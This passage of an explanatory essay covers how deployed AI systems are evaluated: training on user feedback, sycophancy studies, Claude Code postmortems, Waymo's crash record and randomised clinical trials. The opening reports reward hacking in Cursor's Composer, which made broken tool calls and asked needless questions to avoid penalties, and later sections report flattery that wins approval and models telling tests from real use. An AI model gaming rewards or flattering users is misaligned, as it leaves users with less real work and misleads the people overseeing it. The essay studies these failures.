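|---|---|---|
| Attempt the task | 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Break the tool call | 0 | −1 |

Cursor dropped the data from broken tool calls, so those calls earned no penalty. On average, a broken call therefore scored better than a real attempt at any task the model was more likely to fail than complete. Because attempts at hard tasks were usually penalized, training taught the model to attempt them less often and make broken calls instead. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples.

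In the other exploit, Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a clarifying question, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. A question is the right response to an ambiguous request, but the reward never made asking worse than editing, however many questions the model had already asked. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the share of responses containing edits was falling, and changed the reward. Without the change, the share would have dropped sharply.

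Tab's reward also gives zero for doing nothing, which works as intended because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for a suggestion. But a programmer who gives Composer a task wants it done, so avoiding the task is a failure that the reward didn't penalize.

### Do real users expose cheating?

Cursor accepts that training on the live product increases the risk of reward hacking, because the model can exploit any step between the user's reaction and the final score. But it argues that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas "real users trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each exploit can alert Cursor to a problem it needs to fix.

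This is plausible for faults that annoy people immediately. A programmer who asks for an edit and gets yet another question may well complain, while a simulated task has no user to complain. But the two exploits give the argument only limited support. Cursor caught the excessive questions by monitoring how often the model edited code, which a developer can also do in a simulation, and it doesn't say how it found the broken calls. In both cases the reward favoured behaviour that left users with less finished work. Cursor also did not compare how long cheating lasts under each method.

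The argument also holds only if the reward captures what users want, as Cursor itself states. In its GPT-4o update, OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, which probably made its flattery worse, and many users liked the result. Users notice other faults too late for their reactions to affect the reward. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, but a calendar patch that works only in 2028 could remain in the code and count as a success until 2032.

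Cursor expects agents to work for longer between messages, so users will give feedback less often, but on complete results. It thinks this feedback will be clearer, because a person can tell more from a finished feature than from a single edit. The feedback will also take longer to arrive, which will slow the present cycle somewhat.

### Errors that users don't notice

Users who ask an AI system about an unfamiliar subject often cannot easily check the answer. In July 2026, Arena used AI agents with web search to check more than 2 million factual claims from its comparisons. In the general text comparisons, 87% of claims were true, and answers contained about five claims on average. If errors were independent, an answer with five claims would have only a 50% chance of being entirely correct. Errors probably cluster in some answers, so the share of entirely correct answers is likely to be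 higher.

Models' accuracy scores were only weakly related to their scores from human votes. Most of the models that voters liked best ranked lower when accuracy was given more weight. Voters may have noticed the errors but also cared about other qualities, such as usefulness. An answer that avoids errors by making no claims may be useless. Still, a developer who trained a model only on votes would have little assurance that it was becoming more accurate.

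Arena now offers an optional ranking that weights accuracy at 25% and human votes at 75%. An accurate but unhelpful model would still rank low, as would a popular model that often makes things up. The accuracy score covers only claims that a web search can settle, and it depends on how well AI agents check them.

### Satisfaction against benefit

Agreement can raise satisfaction without making an assistant more useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one model that were given different instructions. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to flatter users to different degrees. After a simulated user had repeatedly argued for a wrong answer, the accuracy-first version's final answer was correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version's 59.6% and the most flattering version's 8.7%.

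In a separate experiment, 200 people each discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the accurate version and 4.41 for the ordinary one. Users also found the accurate version less respectful and less trustworthy. Extra flattery brought no detectable gain over the ordinary version, perhaps because that version already agreed with users so often.

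Another 198 people used the versions to get feedback on emails they had written. An AI grader judged their final drafts about equally good whichever version they used. Ratings had made one version look clearly worse in discussions, but this test of results on a different task found no detectable difference. Naveed and Fain can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the way the model expressed it. If the problem was the tone, a developer could improve satisfaction without giving up accuracy.

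Flattery can also harm people who never use the system and so have no chance to rate it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that either affirmed their actions or did not. Those who talked to the affirming system rated themselves 25% higher on being in the right and 10% lower on willingness to repair the relationship. The 2025 preprint of the paper reports that they also rated the system's answers 9% higher in quality.

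The experiment measured people's intentions right after the chat, not whether they later apologized. In further experiments, participants imagined themselves in disputes where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and affirming answers reduced their willingness to make amends by 21% and 28%. A friendlier or more neutral style made no significant difference, which suggests that the affirmation mattered more than the tone.

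People may keep choosing an assistant for reasons other than its usefulness. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Those who did tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. The harm to how users experience human interaction develops over time, so a rating at the end of one conversation can't include it.

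Some users regret following an AI system's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated analysis to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over personal judgements and decisions. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of these effects received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

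In some conversations, users who had sent personal messages written by Claude later said things like "it wasn't me". A thumbs up given when Claude drafted the message would still count as positive feedback. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes preferred the riskier answer. Their study mostly measures the potential for harm, because chat records seldom show what users did next.

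### People who never rate

By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes from over 700 million conversations, though it doesn't ask for a vote in every conversation. The people who respond may differ from those who don't. Suppose 900 of a product's 1,000 users are satisfied, and that 2% of the satisfied users and 10% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The developer gets 18 positive ratings and 10 negative ones, so the approval rate is 64% even though 90% of users are satisfied.

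If the dissatisfied users then become half as likely to rate, approval rises to 78% without anyone being happier. This can make real trends hard to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in Claude's feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not rule out a change in who was giving feedback.

Behavioural signals cover users who never press a feedback button, but only while they keep using the product. If dissatisfied users leave, the average for those who remain can improve even though the system hasn't. An A/B test can reveal this if the developer counts everyone who started with each version, including those who left.

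## Monitoring systems in use

After releasing a system, developers collect records of its use, such as error logs, complaints and accident reports, and search them for faults. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) explains that testing before release can't replace this monitoring because people use a system in ways nobody planned, the data it receives change over time, and the software around a model can fail even when the model stays the same.

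### From a complaint to a test

In the calendar program, the loss of events on 29 February would first appear as a few complaints among many about other things. The developer then has to:

1. Collect the complaints, along with details such as the date and the version of the program.
2. Check whether there are more of them than usual.
3. Reproduce the fault by creating an event on 29 February and watching it disappear.
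4. Find the cause in the code.
5. Fix it, release the new version and check that the complaints stop.
6. Add a test for that date, so that no later change brings the fault back.

Steps 2 and 3 are harder with a language model because its answers vary between attempts and every version draws some complaints.

### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models.

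| Change | In place | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter reasoning by default, to reduce waiting | 4 March to 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| Deletion of old reasoning after an idle hour, to make resuming faster and cheaper | 26 March to 10 April | It became forgetful and repetitive |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | The quality of its code fell |

Anthropic's tests had shown that the first change slightly lowered intelligence and made waits much shorter. The company thought this trade was worthwhile, but users disagreed. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and after a month the company reversed the change. More accurate tests would not have prevented this mistake, because the company had misjudged how much users valued intelligence relative to speed.

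The second change contained a bug. The software was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Staff took over a week to find the cause.

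The third change was an instruction for the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in its final answer, unless the task required more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, staff ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the model's instructions to see what each one did. One test showed a 3% drop for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic immediately withdrew the instruction.

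A drop of that size is easy to miss. If the model usually passes a test 80% of the time and the drop is three percentage points, a developer needs about 1,400 independent attempts with each version to show that chance is an unlikely explanation. Comparing the versions task by task can reduce that number.

Complaints are also hard to learn from without a control group, as the dates show. Anthropic introduced the third change on the day it released Opus 4.7, so a user who noticed worse code that week could not tell whether the new model or the new instruction was responsible. Removing one line at a time answered the question because everything else stayed the same, and an A/B test makes the same kind of controlled comparison with real users.

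### Separating a fault from ordinary variation

Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback. The problems did not appear in its staff's own use or in its tests. Each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general, inconsistent decline.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in its servers in August and September 2025. One sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer texts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third sometimes discarded the most likely next word, and appeared only after engineers removed a workaround that had hidden it.

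The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. To see why a rate of 0.8% is hard to notice, suppose a product handles 10,000 requests a day, and users complain about 2% of normal answers and 20% of degraded ones.

| Share of requests affected | Expected complaints per day |
|---|---|
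| None | 200 |
| 0.8% | 214 |
| 16% | 488 |

The daily number of complaints typically varies by about 14 by chance, so the fault can't be detected at 0.8% but is obvious at 16%. Random variation is proportionally smaller for a more heavily used product, but news stories and new releases also change how much people complain.

The developer could find the smaller fault on the first day by recording which server handled each request. The 80 requests sent to the wrong servers would produce about 16 complaints, whereas 80 normal requests would produce one or two. Anthropic lacked a clear way to connect complaints to its recent changes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, it did not immediately suspect the traffic change it had made that day.

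Anthropic's tests were too noisy to help much, and they missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company responded by developing more sensitive tests and promising to run them continuously on the systems that serve users. The 2026 faults were elsewhere and did not affect customers who used the models directly through the company's API, so tests run through the API would probably have shown normal results.

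After the 2026 faults, Anthropic said that more of its staff would use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to the agent's instructions, and to gradually release any change that might make the agent less intelligent. During the investigation, staff also found a useful way to check code. When they gave Opus 4.7 the faulty change and the related code, it found the deletion bug, while Opus 4.6 did not.

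Both postmortems credit users who sent specific examples. Programmers are unusually good at this because they can often post the exact steps that reproduce a fault, whereas a person who gets slightly worse legal advice may never know it.

### Analysing conversations while protecting privacy

Engineers could reproduce more faults if they read the conversations in which the faults occurred, but those conversations may contain users' private information. Anthropic limits its engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. In 2025 these limits kept engineers from examining some of the conversations they needed.

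A developer can have an AI model read conversations instead of having staff read them. The model writes a short description of each conversation without names or other identifying details, and software groups similar descriptions. Staff see only groups that include a minimum number of users. This could reveal, for example, that many users complain that the assistant forgets things after a break, without showing anyone's code. Automated analysis also makes large studies practical, such as a search of 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant was distorting users' beliefs.

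The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare faults. If staff see only groups of at least 50 users, a dangerous error that affected ten people won't appear. False alarms can also outnumber correct flags. If a fault occurs in one conversation in 1,000 and the model wrongly flags 1% of the others, a search of a million conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms and at most 1,000 correct flags. Someone still has to check a sample of the flagged conversations to estimate how many flags are correct, perhaps using conversations that users have agreed to share.

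### Waymo's crash record

For a driverless car, some of the most important outcomes are easier to define. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, publishes its crash record. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They were involved in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with an estimated 3.77 for human drivers:

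$$1 - \frac{0.67}{3.77} = 82\%$$

This is about 180 crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,020.

Waymo calculates the human crash rate from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the areas it serves. It includes only passenger vehicles on the types of road that its taxis use, and excludes freeways. It counts the number of vehicles in crashes rather than the number of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has had a crash in 100 miles. The second figure is the fair comparison because Waymo counts only its own cars' miles.

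Waymo also corrects for crashes that people don't report to the police, which a federal estimate puts at 32% of injury crashes. The correction amounts to dividing the reported rate by 0.68. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and Waymo's reduction about 74%, so most of the advantage doesn't depend on this estimate.

Waymo weights each part of a city by how much its taxis drive there. Location makes a large difference, since the human rate is 6.71 in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The comparison doesn't adjust for time of day, and the human drivers include people who were drunk or tired. It therefore estimates the improvement over current human driving, which is a lower standard than sober, attentive driving.

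The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by car insurers, used a different method to check an earlier part of the record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read crash descriptions and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to Waymo's own figure. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, based on a small sample.

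The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless taxis often travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo answers that crashes in which an airbag inflated also fell by 82%, and its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Together, these results are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had far fewer injury crashes on city streets than the average human driver.

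### A fault outside the average

In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 cars after its cars drove into highway construction zones at least 13 times, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). The software had failed to recognise construction zones and ramp closures, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports. Waymo had already paused freeway rides before the recall, and it gradually resumed them from late July after making corrections.

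On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard". Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, and paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

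The ban is compatible with the 82% figure. That comparison excludes freeways, and a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone isn't counted as an injury crash. Even if 13 such incidents had each injured someone and Waymo had included them, its advantage would have fallen only from 82% to about 81%. An average over hundreds of millions of miles barely changes when a rare fault appears, even if that fault could kill a road worker. Developers and regulators therefore have to track particular faults separately.

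The 13 incidents were enough to justify a recall, but calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many closures the cars handled correctly. That number would also help show whether a repair had worked. Waymo's first repair did not work well enough, and by late November the company was still developing a remedy for closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

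### The rule of three

A repaired system may run for some time without failing simply because the fault is rare. If it fails in a share $p$ of trials, the chance of $n$ trials in a row without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

If a system completes $n$ trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below $3/n$. This result is known as the rule of three. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one failure occurs.

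The rule also helps interpret Waymo's figures for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in crashes with serious or fatal injuries in each of three cities, because its cars had no such crashes there.

| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Highest plausible rate per million miles | Estimated human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
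| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

In Los Angeles, the record is good evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on this measure. In Atlanta, average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of driving the same distance without such a crash. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles in any of its areas to compare deaths alone statistically with those for human drivers.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the failure rate stays the same and that someone notices every failure. Software updates can change the failure rate. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, says that Waymo's software may differ considerably from the versions that drove many of the recorded miles. Waymo replies that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total, and that dividing the record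 by version would leave too few miles to analyse. Both points are reasonable, so a developer who updates a system often may never have enough data on one version to rule out a rare fault.

### Merged code as a record of useful work

Records of use can also show how much work people do with an AI system. Epoch AI analysed the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for signs that AI was speeding up the engineers who build it. It collected 7,524 changes that the project had accepted from April 2025 to June 2026. Three AI models estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would have needed to make each change without AI, and Epoch AI used the middle estimate. It added up the hours for each day on which any of 41 core contributors had worked.

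| Quarter | Days of work by contributors | Share of days with at least 24 hours of estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 8.2% |

Nobody can do 24 hours of unassisted work in a normal working day, so days with that much work suggest substantial help from AI. The first-quarter figure comes from only two days, but the rise from late 2025 to mid-2026 is much too large to be random variation in the counts.

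The number of hours is less certain than the trend. The models' estimates ranked the changes by size in largely the same order, but for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch AI also treats its figures as an upper limit on the time AI saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or something different.

A merged change is better evidence of useful work than a passed test because the project added it to real software. But a record of merged changes leaves out abandoned attempts, and a large change isn't necessarily valuable. A company that rewarded its engineers or its model for hours of merged work would probably get longer changes. Epoch AI's analysis also lacks a comparison group of similar engineers working without AI, which a controlled trial would provide.

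### Uneven reporting and records kept for compliance

California has required companies testing self-driving cars to report crashes since 2014, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, has had a similar national requirement since 2021. These reports let outsiders study failures that companies might prefer to keep private. However, NHTSA intended the national database mainly for finding defects and enforcing recalls, and it is difficult to use for comparing companies.

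IIHS removed hundreds of duplicates from the reports before analysing them. Of 736 remaining crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, it judged only 22% serious enough for a typical driver to report. Until NHTSA changed the rule in 2025, companies had to report events as minor as a car scraping its underside while entering a parking lot. Waymo's cars accounted for 89 of the more serious crashes, Cruise's for 50 and Zoox's for 10. These counts aren't enough to rank the companies on safety, because the company that drives most may look the most dangerous, and only Waymo published its driverless mileage.

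*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this problem affects deployed AI systems in general. One of its examples is California's reports on disengagements, which occur when a self-driving car under test stops driving itself. A company with better cars may have more disengagements than a competitor if it tests on difficult streets and the competitor stays on quiet roads. Lin and colleagues want evaluators to start with the claim they hope to support, then state what outcome would count as evidence, how many opportunities there were for it to occur, under what conditions, and who recorded it.

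The company with the best records usually has an interest in the result. Waymo's mileage made the comparison with human drivers possible, but Waymo also chose much of the method. It publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation, and the insurers' study provides a partial check. Lin and colleagues have not tested their proposal on a real evaluation, and they accept that compliance records are useful for finding faults. For example, a regulator can decide that cars should stay out of construction zones without knowing how Waymo compares with Zoox.

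More data won't settle a disagreement about what to measure. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than other defendants. The tool's developer used the same records to argue that it was fair by another definition, under which a given score should mean the same risk for every group.

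### Learning after the harm

The most serious objection to monitoring is that people may suffer harm before anyone learns from it. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a related "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may establish rules that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also finds that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. This makes monitoring more necessary, even though it happens only after release.

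Developers can limit the harm by releasing a system gradually. Suppose a fault affects one session in 10,000, the product has a million sessions a day, and the developer takes ten days to find and fix it. A full release would produce about 1,000 failures in that time, while a release to 1% of sessions would produce about ten. But ten failures are much harder to notice among ordinary complaints, so the developer may need longer to find the fault, or may miss it and expand the release.

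Gradual release works best when early failures are minor and reversible, as when a coding agent loses its earlier reasoning. When a single failure could kill someone, developers have to look for warning signs before anyone is hurt, such as a car entering an empty construction zone. Waymo and the regulator had that kind of warning from the freeway incidents in May, but cars with the same fault were on the road again in November.

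## Controlled trials that measure results for people

Monitoring shows what happened to the people who used a system, but not what would have happened to them without it. If patients recover faster at clinics that use an AI assistant, the assistant may be the cause, or well-run clinics may be quicker to buy one. A controlled trial separates these explanations by giving the system to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results.

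### Random assignment and the choice of outcome

Researchers randomly assign clinicians to use the assistant or to work without it. If clinicians could choose, the most conscientious might sign up, and their patients would have done better anyway. With random assignment, skill, enthusiasm and anything nobody thought to measure differ between the groups only by chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

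People in the control group do not get the system and normally use whatever they would have used otherwise, such as a web search, because the system is worth having only if it improves on that. Researchers usually analyze everyone in their assigned group, even those who ignored the system. Dropping the clinicians who never read the assistant's advice would again leave conscientious clinicians overrepresented in the group that had it.

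Researchers should choose the main outcome before they see any data. If they test a useless system on 20 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, the chance that at least one looks like a real effect is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. Publishing the choice in advance stops them from reporting only the outcome that passed by chance.

Companies' A/B tests also assign people at random, but they usually record only what users do inside the product, such as whether they keep an edit. A controlled trial can also measure what happens to people outside the product, such as whether a patient recovered.

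### Medical advice for the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help people decide what to do about symptoms at home. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

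The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to use one of three models or to join a control group. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most searched the web or relied on what they knew.

When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 34.5% of cases. These people chose the right course of action in under 44.2% of cases, no better than the control group. The control group had 1.76 times the model users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the model users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

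The conversations show that information was lost at two points:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| By the model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| By the participant, in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

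Participants often left out symptoms that the model needed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user began with only part of the relevant information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned more symptoms. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one got the correct advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

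Participants then had trouble telling correct suggestions from incorrect ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is little better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with AI models that played patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did well in different scenarios from people. Each model had only ten scenarios, so the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation between simulated and human scores, but the difference in average scores is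 clear.

Participants in this trial only imagined being ill. Someone with a real headache can describe it from experience, but may panic. The trial found no difference between the groups in getting the right care, which matters more than naming the condition.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. AI Consult, a tool built into Penda's electronic medical records, sends the notes to GPT-4o for review whenever a clinician finishes an important field, such as the diagnosis. A green tick means the model found no concerns, and a yellow bell marks optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can leave the record unchanged.

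*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits in early 2025, after Penda had given AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the visits with AI Consult. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that the physicians found diagnostic errors in about a third of the visits without the tool, and treatment errors in more than half.

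The researchers also had GPT-4.1 grade the visits, and its grades showed larger reductions, of 19% and 22%. If the physicians were right, a developer who relied on the automated grader would have overestimated the benefit.

OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. A more important limitation is that the physicians saw only the records, because a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can improve the record without changing the patient's care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients gave this information.

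In the first month, clinicians who could see AI Consult's alerts left serious problems in the record almost as often as those for whom the tool ran invisibly. Penda then began coaching clinicians and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues, and the tool's effect grew. The study therefore measured the combined benefit of the tool and Penda's efforts to get clinicians to use it.

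### Better records, similar recovery

On 22 April 2025, four days after that study ended, a largely different research team began a trial of AI Consult at Penda that tracked what happened to patients. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients and randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis. Callers followed up by phone on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six family physicians decided which cases counted as failures. Neither the callers nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

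Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had AI Consult and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. But some clinics contributed many more patients to one group than to the other; one had 1,088 in the AI group and 401 in the control group. After adjusting for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show whether AI Consult reduced treatment failures.

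The panel also rated the records of 2,000 visits. With AI Consult, the odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan.

These improvements may have had little effect on patients partly because clinicians often ignored good advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but the clinicians fully followed only 19.5%. Unlike Penda's earlier rollout, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. Some clinicians in the control group may also have had AI Consult until the previous week and learned from it, which would have narrowed the difference between the groups.

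### How many patients a trial needs

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit could easily go unnoticed. To compare two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a trial needs roughly this many patients in each group:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For a fall from 2.0% to 1.8%, the formula gives

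$$\frac{7.84 \times 0.0373}{0.002^2} \approx 73{,}000$$

This assumes that every patient provides independent information. But patients of the same clinician all depend on that clinician's skill, so 90 of them provide less information than 90 patients who each see a different clinician. Agweyu and colleagues assumed that this clustering increased the number of patients needed by half.

| Fall in treatment failure | Patients per group | With clustering |
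|---|---|---|
| From 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 3,500 |
| From 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 16,200 |
| From 2.0% to 1.8% | 73,000 | 110,000 |

The trial enrolled about 113 patients a day. At that rate, finding 220,000 would take more than five years.

Even a fall to 1.8% could be worthwhile, because it would prevent two failures per 1,000 patients and Penda records over 1,000 visits a day. The model cost about $0.04 per patient, so each failure prevented would cost about $20 in model use. The trial makes it unlikely that AI Consult halves treatment failures, but the tool may still provide a smaller benefit that would justify its price. The trial also had too few patients to rule out rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital.

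### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers often face the same problem. When the outcome patients care about is rare or slow to appear, they may use a surrogate outcome, a measurement that changes sooner or more often. Blood pressure, for example, is a common surrogate for strokes.

A surrogate can mislead even if it predicts the outcome well in untreated patients. Heart-attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors gave many of them drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo. This is an example of causal Goodhart, in which improving a measure that correlates with a goal does not advance the goal. To validate a surrogate, researchers need trials showing that treatments that improve the surrogate also improve the outcome.

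The quality of a medical record is a surrogate for the patient's recovery. The AI Consult trial can't show whether the tool mainly improved the records or also improved care in ways too small to detect, and there is some evidence for each. The trial found no improvement in how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly, but this comparison covered only 315 patients with a fever. Average spending on antibiotics across all patients was $0.15 lower with the tool, which suggests that it changed some prescriptions. Most patients in both groups recovered, so a better treatment plan often had little chance to make a difference within two weeks.

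Software has similar surrogates. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed 300 million records of work at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools increased coding productivity, but the amount of software the firms produced did not increase as much. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. A company that measured only how much code its programmers wrote would have overestimated the benefit. The study was not randomised, and the firms that adopted AI early may have differed from the others in ways the comparison did not capture.

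### How long programmers take with AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) avoided such surrogates by measuring how long programmers took to finish real tasks. The trial, run by METR, involved 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They submitted tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI for each one. Because the tasks were defined before this decision, AI could not make the programmers look more productive by producing longer code or splitting one job into several.

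The trial covered 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers estimated the effect of AI as

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time without AI}} - 1$$

Tasks took about 19% longer with AI than without it. The programmers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a reduction of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

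The programmers knew their projects well, and the projects had strict standards for code. The AI tools dated from early 2025. METR also tested an AI agent alone on 18 tasks from two of the same projects, and its staff judged that all the patches they reviewed needed more work. METR thinks this extra work may help explain why models that did well on benchmarks did not make programmers faster.

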